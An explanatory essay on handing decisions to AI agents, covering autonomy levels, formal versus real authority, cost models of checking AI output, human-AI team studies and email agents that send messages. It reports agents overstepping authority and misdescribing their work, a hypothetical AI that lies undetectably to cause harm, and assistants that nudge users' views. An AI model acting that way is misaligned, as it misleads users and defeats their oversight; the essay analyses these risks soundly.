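# Delegating Cognitive Tasks to AI Agents: From Tool to Cognitive Proxy

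## Advice, delegation and who really decides

Delegating a cognitive task to an AI system means giving it work that a person would otherwise do by thinking, such as answering a letter, searching the case law or comparing two drugs. People have long handed arithmetic to calculators and route planning to satellite navigation. Chatbots that run on large language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce more of it) widened the range of work people could hand over, but a person usually still had to put the chatbot's answer to use. An AI agent carries out a task in several steps and can act on the world, for example by sending a message or running code. The person or organisation it acts for is called its principal.

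Agents make it harder to say who decides. Someone who clicks "approve" under an agent's plan is the decision-maker on record. Whether she decided in any fuller sense depends on what happened before the click, and judging that requires breaking the decision into its parts.

### The steps of a decision

A decision has roughly six steps: setting the aim, gathering information, framing the options, choosing one, acting on it and reviewing the result, though real decisions loop back and skip steps. AI can take over some of these steps and leave the rest to a person. With email, an assistant may read the thread and draft three replies, and the person picks one and sends it. In legal research, a system may find and rank earlier rulings, while the lawyer decides what argument they must support and which of them to cite. In medicine, a system may compare the patient's record with the guidelines and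 recommend a drug, while the doctor prescribes it and sees at the next visit whether it worked.

Framing is the easiest step to delegate without noticing. If an AI agent drafts three replies to an invitation and all of them accept, the person who picks the politest one has chosen a tone without considering whether to go.

The steps the AI performs also distinguish three roles it can play. A tool does a bounded task that the person has specified. An adviser gathers information, frames options and may recommend one, and the person then weighs the recommendation against her own reasons. A cognitive proxy is an AI system whose judgment replaces the person's, whether or not she formally approves the result.

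| Step | Tool | Adviser | Cognitive proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the aim | Person | Person | Person, at least in outline |
| Gathering information | AI, to instructions | Mostly AI | AI |
| Framing options | Person | AI, or both | AI |
| Choosing | Person | Person | AI, sometimes over a person's signature |
| Acting | Either, to instructions | Person | Usually AI |
| Reviewing | Person | Person | Person, often from the AI's own account |

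Whether an AI system is an adviser or a proxy depends on how people use it, not on anything in the software. A recommendation is advice to a doctor who has examined the patient and formed a view, but the same recommendation replaces the judgment of a doctor who just signs it at the end of a double shift. A vendor's description of its product as an "assistant" is therefore a poor guide to which role it will play.

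### Levels of automation, and what agents add

Engineers faced a simpler version of this problem decades ago. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting organisations' own AI agents by risk, traces graduated levels of automation to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. A single scale like that implies that every gain in automation takes some control away from the person. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that readers had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

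Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, classified automation by type as well as by level. Their four types are acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and a designer can automate each to a different degree. A legal search engine, for example, might automate most of the work of acquiring information but little of the deciding. They also warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", so designers cannot assume that the rest of a job will stay the same when part of it is automated.

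Their four types cover the middle of the six steps. They leave out setting the aim and reviewing the outcome, presumably because in a cockpit or a power station somebody had fixed the aim long before anyone switched the system on. With agents, the aim is no longer fixed in advance. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) points out that older automated systems worked within fixed sets of actions, whereas people instruct agents in loose everyday language. An agent told to "fix a piece of code" has to interpret the request, plan the work, pick the actions and decide how to report them. The user therefore delegates decisions about how to do the task as well as the task itself. Because the agent also writes the report, the user often has to review the work from the agent's own account of it.

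Mittal and colleagues identified 23 kinds of failure in 163,487 posts from Reddit communities about AI agents, including agents overstepping their authority and misdescribing what they did. They then presented concrete failure scenarios to 73 experienced users. The failures these users considered most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. This finding reflects the perceptions of people who already use agents a good deal, and the Reddit posts show what kinds of failure occur but not how often. Still, it raises a concern about any arrangement that relies on users to catch mistakes. Mittal and colleagues also cite work by Pochampally and colleagues in which users regretted delegating when an agent had exceeded its permission, even where they rated the final result a success, which suggests that people care who made a decision apart from how it turned out.

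*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines a newer set of five levels by the role that an agent leaves to the user. Its example is a user who wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An *operator* plans the research herself, while the agent suggests search queries or completes her code. A *collaborator* splits the work with the agent and can take over any part of it. A *consultant* comments on a plan that the agent makes and carries out; she can pause the agent but may be unable to take over. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it needs her approval in a risky situation, and an *observer* can only watch. Feng and colleagues insist that autonomy is a design decision separate from ability, since a developer can make a very capable agent ask before every action.

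Such a level describes how much involvement a design allows, which may be more than the person actually has. Keeping a human in the loop means that a person must review or approve what an automated system does, but this guarantees only that someone clicks a button. *Everything but the Software* (2026), a case study of building software with agents, points out that an approval record alone cannot establish that anyone weighed the alternatives independently.

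### Doing the work and setting the standard

Ru (2026), in *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition*, distinguishes executing a mental operation from what Ru calls cognitive governance, which means setting the goals and criteria, deciding the next step, determining when to stop and making the final judgment. A historian can have an AI system retrieve, summarise and calculate all day and still govern the work, because she posed the question, settled what would count as evidence and decided when she had read enough. Conversely, someone may type every word of a grant application herself but take both the outline and her idea of what makes a good application from a chatbot. Judging by hours of AI use, we would wrongly conclude that the historian had handed over more control.

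Ru's paper is a theoretical proposal with untested predictions, and the most direct evidence it cites, a three-wave survey by Zhu and colleagues, relies on people's reports of their own thinking. One can accept the distinction between governance and execution before those predictions are tested, since it is mainly a matter of describing cases correctly. But agents blur it. "Book me a reasonable hotel" openly delegates the booking and, with it, the decision about what counts as reasonable. The principal can take back some of that decision by setting a price limit and naming a district, though she cannot list everything she would care about if she saw it. A loose instruction therefore delegates some governance along with execution. This matters most for judgment calls, where the evidence leaves more than one defensible option, because choosing the standard then comes close to choosing the answer.

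### Formal and real authority

Economists had terms for this gap between approving and deciding well before anyone applied them to software. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. Shareholders formally control the board, but the board may follow the top executives, who often rubber-stamp the projects their divisions propose.

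In an economic model of delegation, a principal and her subordinate each choose how much effort to spend on gathering information. The principal has formal authority and can always reverse her subordinate's decision, but she refrains when he knows much more than she does and their objectives are not too far apart, because overruling him would risk picking something worse. A principal with too many decisions under her also loses control of them, because she has no time to become informed about each, even though she keeps the right to make them. If the subordinate is a well-informed AI system and the principal is a busy doctor or manager, we should expect a sensible person to rubber-stamp the system's decisions, without assuming that the person is lazy.

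*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as transferring authority, responsibility and accountability as well as dividing work. These can move together between people, but when the delegate is software, real authority can move while accountability stays with whoever signed, because a medical board can strike off a doctor but has no comparable sanction for a model.

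One way to tell who holds real authority over a decision is to ask whether it would have changed if the AI had recommended something else, and whether the person would know why. Suppose a system recommends drug A and the doctor prescribes it. If she would have prescribed A even if the system had recommended drug B, the system had no real authority over this prescription. If she would have switched to B because the system pointed out an interaction that she had missed and could confirm in the record, it would have changed her decision for a reason she understood, as good advice does. If she would have switched to B but could say only that the system recommended it, she is deferring to the system, because she accepts its choice and would also have accepted a different one.

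A language model can supply a fluent rationale for either drug, so in the second half of the test, repeating the rationale should not count as knowing why. Being able to say what would have led her to refuse is a better sign. A person also cannot easily run the test on herself, because she sees only the recommendation she got. Researchers can run it by varying the recommendation at random, as Anthropic did in a trial with expert analysts and an agent that had a built-in preference. The test shows only who holds authority over the decision. Deferring to the system may still be the right policy if it really is better informed and its goals match the patient's.

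### Offloading, surrender, bias and aversion

Psychologists study this delegation as cognitive offloading, the use of something outside the head, such as a shopping list, to reduce the mental work of a task. Past tools took over separate processes such as memory or computation, but AI also takes on analysis and decision-making. The offloading researcher Evan Risko told Pillay (2026), in *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?*, that AI has begun "to creep into the things we thought were cognitively ours".

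Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use a separate term, cognitive surrender, for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. Someone who uses a calculator outsources a discrete task but keeps hold of the problem, whereas someone who surrenders no longer constructs an answer. In their experiments with reasoning puzzles, the researchers secretly set an assistant to be right or wrong, and people's accuracy rose and fell with the assistant's. The boundary is less clear than these definitions suggest. A person who asks a chatbot for the capital of Mongolia and writes down the answer has shown minimal scrutiny, but there is nothing wrong with that. Surrender becomes worrying when the question calls for the person's own evaluation. Shaw concedes to Pillay that relying on AI can be appropriate for structured tasks such as coding, and worries more about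 questions with no right answer, which people can only settle for themselves.

Automation bias, an older idea from research on automated decision aids, is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when correct information contradicts it. For example, a pharmacist might have a patient's allergy in front of her but still dispense the drug because the screen shows no warning. Surrender does not require such a conflict, since the person may never have looked for anything that could contradict the machine.

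Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which people reject an algorithm's advice even though it does better than the alternative, typically after they have seen it make a mistake. Both failings can occur in the same office, or even in the same person, who trusts a system blindly for months and then drops it after a single embarrassing error. Urging people to be more sceptical may correct overreliance but worsen aversion. Ideally, people would rely on a system according to how reliable it is on the task at hand, but they need some way to judge that reliability.

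### The ironies of automation

People can also have a reason to refuse the machine. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) described an automated plant where operators switched back to manual control at night unless a manager was present. She linked this to the importance operators place on their skill. Skilled operators know they can take over if necessary, but without that skill, the job is very boring and still carries great responsibility.

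Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" is about the control of industrial processes, with some examples from flight decks. She argues that designers automate whatever they can work out how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks, including stepping in when something goes wrong. But stepping in takes skills that fade without use. It also takes a feel for the current state of the process, which manual operators used to get by coming into the control room a quarter to half an hour early. An operator who has only been watching must act on minimal information, when the process is probably misbehaving and needs more skill than usual. A person is in much the same position when they open a dispute that an agent has been conducting by email for two weeks and have to answer within the hour.

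Even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention on a source for at most about half an hour if almost nothing happens there. Making them keep a log helps little, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge's deeper objection is that designers install a computer because it decides better than the operator, then ask the operator to check its decisions. She called this "an impossible task", because an operator whose judgment was not good enough to make the decisions has no clear basis for accepting or rejecting them. The most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may therefore require the most spending on training.

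The objection is strongest where checking a decision means making it again, which is not always the case. A lawyer can find out in a minute whether a ruling cited by an AI system exists, even if finding it herself would have taken much longer. But to judge whether it is the best ruling for the argument, she needs most of what she would have needed to choose it herself. The time and effort needed to check an AI's output can therefore vary enormously within a single task.

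Bainbridge also relayed a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The corresponding fear about AI is deskilling, in which people lose the ability to do a task after leaving it to a machine. Zana Buçinca, who designs interactions between people and AI, told Pillay that we are "killing the path to become an expert" while assuming that experts will be there to supervise. Sam Gilbert, who researches cognition at University College London, is sceptical. He says maps weakened our incentive to memorise routes but not our capacity to do so. He and Buçinca are partly addressing different questions. Gilbert doubts that technology changes basic human abilities, and he may well be right, but Bainbridge's argument depends only on the more modest claim that particular trained skills fade without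 practice and that people who never practise never acquire them.

One could settle this case by case by testing people with the AI switched off. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose a "human cognitive drift rate", where $Q_H(t)$ is a person's unaided performance at time $t$:

$$HCDR = \frac{Q_H(t_2) - Q_H(t_1)}{t_2 - t_1}$$

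A radiologist who reads 85% of a set of test scans correctly in January and 79% of an equally hard set in July has drifted by minus one percentage point a month. Di Santi and Florida call negative drift delegation. They call zero or positive drift amplification, provided that the person and AI together also outperform the better of the two working alone. The labels are a little unfair to delegation, because a person who never had a skill can't lose it by delegating. They tested the measures only in a computer simulation, with skill loss as one of the settings, so their results cannot show that real people deteriorate. In the simulation, the pair did not outperform its better member even with skill loss switched off. It did so only after they added a term that let the person's ability contribute to the joint result. This result depends heavily on how they built the model, but it fits the doctor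 who keeps all her skill and signs prescriptions without reading them, so that her skill has no effect on what is prescribed.

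## When handing over a decision pays

A person can make a decision herself, have an AI make it and check the answer, or hand it over completely. A simple model with invented numbers helps illustrate which option is best.

### A small cost model

Suppose an insurance clerk has to decide whether a policy covers a claim. Working alone, she is right with probability $h$, and her time costs $t$. The AI is right with probability $a$ and costs next to nothing to run. A wrong decision costs $L$, whoever makes it. Checking the AI's answer costs her $c$. When she checks, she catches a share $q$ of its errors and wrongly overturns a share $f$ of its correct answers. The expected costs per claim are:

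$$\text{Alone: } (1-h)L + t$$

$$\text{AI with checking: } (1-a)(1-q)L + afL + c$$

$$\text{Handed over: } (1-a)L$$

In the formula for checking, the first term is the loss from AI errors she misses, and the second is the loss from errors she introduces. Let $h=0.90$, $a=0.95$, $t=10$, $c=4$, $q=0.6$ and $f=0.02$.

| | An error costs 100 | An error costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 20 | 110 |
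| AI with checking | 7.9 | 43 |
| Handed over | 5 | 50 |

Checking costs 4 and lowers the error rate by 1.1 percentage points, from 5% to 3.9%, so it is worthwhile only if $L$ is above about 364. She should therefore hand over the small claims and check the large ones. She should never work alone, because the AI is cheaper and more accurate than she is.

A better clerk, with $h$ at 0.98, should hand over claims where an error costs less than about 333, decide the rest herself and never check. In practice, someone that good would probably also be better at checking, which would make checking worthwhile again.

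### When checking adds errors

Checking removes $(1-a)q$ errors per claim and adds $af$. It therefore lowers the error rate only if

$$\frac{1-a}{a} > \frac{f}{q}$$

With these numbers, $f/q$ is one-thirtieth, and the condition holds only when $a$ is below about 0.968. If the AI improves to 0.98 and the clerk is as careful as before, her checking raises the error rate from 2% to about 2.8%, because there are fewer errors for her to correct and more correct answers she could mistakenly change.

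She may not stay as careful, and the effect depends on how her attention slips. If she lets every other claim through unread, $q$, $f$ and $c$ all halve. Checking still breaks even at 364, but it does half as much good. It's worse if she reads every claim but notices less. If $q$ falls to 0.3 while $f$ stays at 0.02, the error rate with checking is 5.4%, and she would do better to hand over every claim, however large. The threshold is a $q$ of 0.38. Bainbridge's point that attention fades quickly when almost nothing happens suggests that $q$ will tend to fall as the AI gets better, which is also when checking is less useful.

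Real reviewers can also have a much higher $f$ than 2%. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analysed seven clinical studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw one from a real or simulated AI, and then made a final decision. They prove that if the AI is more accurate than the doctor, and the doctor keeps any answer that matches the AI's, the final decisions are more accurate than the AI's only if the doctor's correct overrides outnumber the wrong ones. In a study of knee scans, radiologists overrode the AI correctly 202 times and wrongly 238 times. Their final decisions were 77% accurate, while the AI alone was 80% accurate. The final decisions were more accurate than both the doctors alone and the AI alone in only three of the seven studies.

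Their counts also give real values for $q$ and $f$. The radiologists ended with the right answer in 66% of the cases the AI got wrong ($q$) and with the wrong answer in 20% of the cases it got right ($f$). Across the seven studies, $q$ ranged from 29% to 86% and $f$ from about 5% to 20%. Even the doctors with the highest ratio of $q$ to $f$ could have improved on an AI's accuracy only if it was below about 88%. This assumes their habits would stay the same, but doctors would presumably overrule an AI less if they knew it was right 95% of the time.

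The failures seem to have come from doctors trusting the AI too little. In the data from Campagner and colleagues, when the radiologists were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 202 of 223 cases. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched in only 46 of 284. The other three studies in which the combination fell short of the AI show the same pattern. Campagner and colleagues attribute the failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI wears down the doctors' willingness to correct it, but a campaign against overreliance would have made these doctors' results worse.

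### Human–AI teams in experiments

The shortfall also appears outside medicine. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, teams of a human and an AI outperformed humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but fell 0.23 short of the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

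The result depended heavily on whether the human or the AI was better alone. When the human was better, teams outperformed both members by 0.46 on average, but when the AI was better, teams did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. One set of experiments used the same set-up for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, people 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. In the cost model, this means that $q$ and $f$ depend on $h$, so the people best able to check an AI's work are often those who need its help least.

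Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 comparisons in 420 papers, they found that teams beat humans alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons where the experimenters had also tested the AI alone, teams fell 0.35 short of the better member. This shortfall is larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so the change may not be real. The analysis covers only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to appear, so the systems tested are generally weaker than current ones. If AI has since pulled further ahead of people on these tasks, the cost model predicts a larger shortfall today.

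Teams did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task. The 2024 analysis found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few for a firm conclusion. The newer evidence is better but still only a correlation, since experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. It does fit the model, in which checking a complete answer takes a lot of effort and having each side do only the part it is good at makes that check unnecessary.

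A team can also beat its better member if the two make different mistakes. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) studied rules that combine two answers according to each party's confidence. They argue that no such rule can help once the errors are too strongly correlated, as they might be for two radiologists who trained at the same hospital and tend to miss the same things. Their formula for this limit is exact only when both parties do little better than chance, so it gives no usable threshold for an AI that is right 95% of the time. Their analysis also doesn't cover discussions in which the parties arrive at an answer neither had before.

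Medical diagnosis provides some evidence for the general idea. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses found that groups of humans and AI systems outperformed either alone because their errors differed systematically. But most offices have a person read an AI's output and decide. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reports that researchers understand much less about when this approach produces gains than they do about combining independent judgments statistically, where gains are well documented.

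*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) compared three ways of making decisions in a stock management experiment. In the first, participants decided with the help of a conventional optimisation algorithm. In the second, they decided after seeing a recommendation from a language model that had received the algorithm's output. In the third, the language model decided without them. Participants who had the language model's advice scored about 10% higher than the better of the other two arrangements.

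### Who will make the effort

The cost model treats the clerk's accuracy as fixed, but how hard she works may depend on whether her work matters. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) includes this effect in a version of Aghion and Tirole's model of delegation.

A manager wants to pick a project and can give the final say to an employee or to an AI. The manager's favourite project is worth $B$ to the manager and $\beta b$ to the employee. The employee's favourite is worth $b$ to the employee but only $\alpha B$ to the manager. The employee finds out what the projects are worth with probability $e$, which rises with her effort. The AI finds out with probability $E$ at no extra cost and then recommends the manager's favourite. Whoever has the final say picks a project if they know what the projects are worth and otherwise follows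 the other's recommendation. If neither knows, they pick a safe project worth nothing.

If the AI has the final say, the employee's work matters only when the AI finds nothing, so her expected gain from finding out is $(1-E)b$. If she has the final say, finding out always lets her choose her favourite, and her gain is $(1-E\beta)b$. This gain is at least as large because $\beta$ is at most one, so she works at least as hard when she has authority, and usually harder. Athey and colleagues warn that giving the AI authority may tempt the employee to "fall asleep at the wheel".

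Suppose, for example, that $B=100$, $b=1$, $\alpha=0.9$, $\beta=0.5$ and $E=0.6$, and let effort $e$ reduce the employee's payoff by $e^2/2$. With the AI in charge, the employee finds out 40% of the time and the manager's expected payoff is 74.4. With the employee in charge, those figures rise to 70% and 81. So the manager should leave her in charge, even though the AI always picks what the manager wants when it knows what that is.

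Without any AI, the employee would always find out, and the manager could expect 90. In this example, an AI has to succeed about 89% of the time before it is worth having. Few people would discover everything if left to themselves, so the example overstates what the employee would achieve alone. But it shows why a manager might sensibly choose a less reliable AI than the best one available. Athey and colleagues also describe an "antagonistic" AI, biased towards projects the employee dislikes, so that she works hard to avoid having to follow it. Few managers would buy worse software on purpose, but they could apply the same logic more mildly by hiding the AI's answer until the employee has committed to one of her own.

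This is pure theory, with no data on how people respond. It may also be too favorable to the AI. In the basic model, an AI that has learned nothing makes no recommendation, so nobody acts on an uninformed guess. A language model will usually produce an answer even when it has no relevant information.

### Prediction, judgment and what the model omits

Someone also has to judge how bad an error would be. The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb distinguish prediction, which fills in missing information, from judgment, which determines how much the possible outcomes matter. Suppose two growers accept a forecast that gives a 20% chance of frost. One has a crop worth ten times the cost of covering it, so she should cover it whenever the chance of frost exceeds 10%. The other has a crop worth only three times the cost of covering it, so she should wait until the chance exceeds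 33%. Given this forecast, only the first grower should cover her crop.

An AI agent that covers the crop by itself has to act on some value for the crop, even if nobody has specified one. In the insurance model, $L$ hides the same issue, since wrongly refusing a claim and wrongly paying one will rarely be equally bad. Human judgment may not become more valuable as AI makes prediction easier. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) assumes that tools for thinking replace skill in carrying out a task, but they may or may not complement judgment, depending on the type of tool.

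Tomašev and colleagues list several features of a task that should affect whether to delegate it. Three of them show where the cost model is too simple.

The first is verifiability, how easily someone can confirm that the result is right. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof, which makes $c$ tiny and $q$ close to one. Open-ended research has no such test, and a reviewer may not be able to estimate $q$, because she never learns which errors she missed. The model also treats each check separately. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an expert can oversee only so many agents before fatigue makes her unreliable, so a check with $c = 4$ on its own may have a much higher $c$ as the fiftieth of the day.

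$L$ is lower when errors can be undone. An email, for example, is easy to change until it is sent. Suppose an error costs 1,000 if it stands, but someone catches nine in ten in time and can undo each of these for 20. The average cost of an error is then 118. The clerk should now hand the decision over, although she should have checked it when every error cost 1,000. A delay before an agent's actions take effect may therefore be worth more than an approval step, if someone notices the errors during the delay.

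Subjective tasks are harder to fit into the model. When someone asks for a compelling logo, no design is factually correct, so $a$ has no clear meaning. Tomašev and colleagues recommend that people specify what they value through repeated feedback on such tasks. The model can't represent this process because it assumes that the clerk knows what a right answer would be before she starts. It also covers only a single decision, so it leaves out the possibility that a clerk who hands over every claim this year will be worse at deciding and checking next year.

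### Delegating to an AI with different goals

Besides making accidental errors, an AI may pursue something other than what its user wants. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that developers have optimised to seem helpful during the conversation. Such a chatbot may emphasise a product's surprising features instead of giving a balanced view, even if everything it tells the user is true.

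*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) considers a much more extreme case, in which a designer doesn't know whether an AI is trying to help or to do as much harm as possible. She knows that a risky treatment will work for 40% of patients. Treating a patient correctly is worth 1, treating one wrongly is worth −1, and leaving one untreated is worth 0. Without further information she would treat nobody. She can give the AI an extra attribute that splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and ask it how the need for treatment differs between them.

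Suppose the 40% group contains exactly the patients who need treatment. A helpful AI reports this, and the designer gains 0.4 per patient. A harmful one reports that nobody in that group needs treatment, but that two-thirds of the other 60% do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report matches everything the designer knows, and comparing the AI's totals with past records would not catch the lie. She treats the whole 60% group, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6 per patient.

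She can protect herself by limiting how many patients the AI can affect. If she gives it an attribute that singles out just under 20% of them, it can no longer persuade her to treat the rest, because it would have to claim that at least half of the remaining 80% or so need treatment, which is more than the known total. She now stands to gain or lose about 0.2 per patient. With these payoffs, she should give the AI the full attribute if she puts the chance that the AI is harmful below one-third, the narrower attribute if she puts it between one-third and one-half, and nothing if she puts it above one-half.

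Those thresholds look reckless for medicine, where few hospitals would accept a 30% chance of sabotage. They follow from assuming that a wrong treatment does only as much harm as a right one does good, and that only the best and worst cases count. If harm weighs more heavily, the thresholds fall. The case for limiting an AI's influence to a small share of decisions doesn't depend on the exact thresholds, and it applies equally to an agent with a spending limit and one that advises on treatment.

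Most misalignment is mild, and people already live with plenty of it. For example, they pay financial advisers whose fees they would prefer to avoid, because the advisers know more than they do. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether to delegate depends on how accurate an agent's beliefs are, how close its values are to the principal's, and which options it has available (its reach).

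In one example, Alice can open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. If she always opens it, she earns 2 on average. Bob can rule out one wrong value before deciding for her, but he values every outcome at either 4 more or 3 less than she does. Letting him decide would earn her about 1.92, so his better information doesn't quite make up for his different values. In another example, Bob shares Alice's beliefs and values but can choose from five boxes, while she has three. If each opens only the boxes worth opening, a random box is worth about 0.67 to her and 1.9 to him. She should delegate even if he keeps 1 for himself.

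Handing over every possible decision is much harder to justify. Herrmann and colleagues prove that, for idealised rational agents, delegation without any limits requires near-perfect alignment. If Alice, knowing everything about how Bob thinks, would still rank even one pair of options differently from him, she should not let him choose when those are the only two options. Asking whether an agent is trustworthy therefore makes little sense without specifying which decisions it would make.

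People can only decide what to delegate using the information they have, though. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models a person who hands over whole categories of cases to an AI and doesn't review its choices. Someone using an agent to book flights can tell a business trip from a holiday, but she may not know enough about the market to tell which holidays the agent will book badly. She delegates a category if she expects the agent to do better than she would across the category as a whole. Developers should therefore optimise the agent for the categories users will hand over, even if this lowers its overall accuracy.

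The insurance clerk can use the same reasoning to improve on her original options. Suppose four-fifths of claims are routine, and the AI gets 99% of those right but only 79% of the unusual ones, for an overall accuracy of 95%. If an error costs 1,000, handing over everything costs 50 per claim and checking everything costs 43. Handing over the routine claims and deciding the unusual ones herself costs only 30, as long as she can tell the two kinds apart before the AI handles them.

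## Email replies, from suggested wording to agents that send

Most inboxes mix routine messages with a few that need thought, so email seems well suited to handing over the routine ones and keeping the rest. Over about ten years, software has taken over typing replies, then composing them, and now sometimes reading the messages and sending the replies too.

### From three short replies to an agent

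*Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) described a Google system that offered ready-made email replies, which a phone user could send with one tap. In an initial study, about a quarter of email replies were no longer than 20 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks). One model estimated whether a message was likely to get a short answer. If so, a second model, trained on past email, scored possible answers by how probable they were as replies. The system could pick only from a list of common sentences that Google had filtered for quality, to avoid suggesting overly familiar replies such as "thanks hon!".

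The model's highest-scoring replies tended to be the same answer in different words. When a message proposed a chat on Tuesday or Wednesday, all ten top replies accepted. Google's engineers therefore grouped replies by meaning and showed suggestions from different groups. *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017) adds a rule: if two of the three suggestions are positive, the third must be negative, and vice versa. This gives the user an option to decline, but conditional answers are still missing, such as coming for an hour or only if someone else can drive.

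By 2016, Smart Reply was assisting with 10% of the replies people sent from phones in Google's Inbox app. Later assistants drafted whole messages. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) cites a comparison by Fu and colleagues in which people finished faster when the software suggested a complete email, but became editors. Those who received suggestions one sentence at a time kept a greater sense of agency and wrote more original content.

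In November 2026, Google extended two Gmail features to many more work and school accounts, one that summarises long threads and one that drafts replies (Sood, 2026, *Google brings Gemini email summaries and writing tools to more Gmail users*). Someone who uses both can reply to a twenty-message thread after reading only a one-paragraph summary.

An agent can do the whole job, including the sending:

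| | Who reads the message | Who writes the reply | Who decides to send it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Reply | Person | Software, from a fixed list | Person |
| Drafting assistant | Person, perhaps only in summary | AI | Person |
| Agent with approval | AI, and the person if she chooses | AI | Person |
| Agent without approval | AI | AI | AI, under a general instruction |

### Who approves the email

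In August 2026, Anthropic let its assistant Claude send email from Gmail. In its announcement, quoted in TechRadar's *I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply*, the company told users, "You control when it needs your approval." By default, Claude asked before sending each email. Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you* lists three settings for each type of action: always allow, needs approval and block. Reading and searching are initially set to "always allow", while replying and deleting are set to "needs approval".

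That default soon changed for many users. An October update to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) said that Auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, an automated check replaces the user's approval of each action. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude can then send email without asking unless the check flags the message as risky or the user's organisation requires approval, and the check "can miss risky actions". Users who want to approve emails themselves have to choose Manual mode or, where available, an "Always ask" setting.

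There is a reasonable argument for the change. Anthropic reports that in its tests of Claude Code, its coding agent, Auto mode caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. This is believable if people who get dozens of approval requests stop reading them. But the result may not apply to email. A command that wipes a disk is dangerous almost regardless of who runs it, while "Yes, we can do that for £4,000" is a mistake only if the sender would have charged more. An automated check might notice an email that gives away a password, but it has much less information to help it detect a wrong price.

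OpenAI's ChatGPT can also send email. *I tried ChatGPT's new email feature* (Barlow, 2026) reports that in June it could send a message without the user opening Gmail, but couldn't add an attachment. By September, Legouge (2026) was testing it on sorting and filing as well as sending, in *J’ai confié ma boîte Gmail à ChatGPT*. The email company SMTPfast (2026), which released a ChatGPT plugin in December, says ChatGPT asks for approval of each email sent through the plugin unless the user changes its permissions.

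Google appears to be more cautious with its own assistant. *Google could soon let Gemini handle your Gmail inbox for you* (Gangwar, 2026) describes text found in the Gmail app for an unreleased feature that puts a "Start with Gemini" button beside each task. Gemini would work on the task by itself but wait for confirmation before sending anything. Google may change the feature or never release it. In late November, Google announced new controls on how AI assistants access Gmail. The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* reports complaints from business customers and developers that the controls could make agents harder to build.

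### What suggestions do to the writer

Even a person who approves every word may say something she would not have said alone. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others used an assistant that suggested continuations, and the researchers had secretly instructed it to argue that social media is either good or bad.

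People whose assistant favoured social media were twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that it was good, and the assistant that opposed social media had a similar effect in the opposite direction. The average difference in what people wrote was about half a standard deviation. Convenience explained some of the effect, since the people who finished fastest shifted most towards their assistant's view. But the difference was still about a third of a standard deviation among people who took four to six minutes, which is ample time to write five sentences.

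Their stated opinions also shifted, but less. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. The effects were 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

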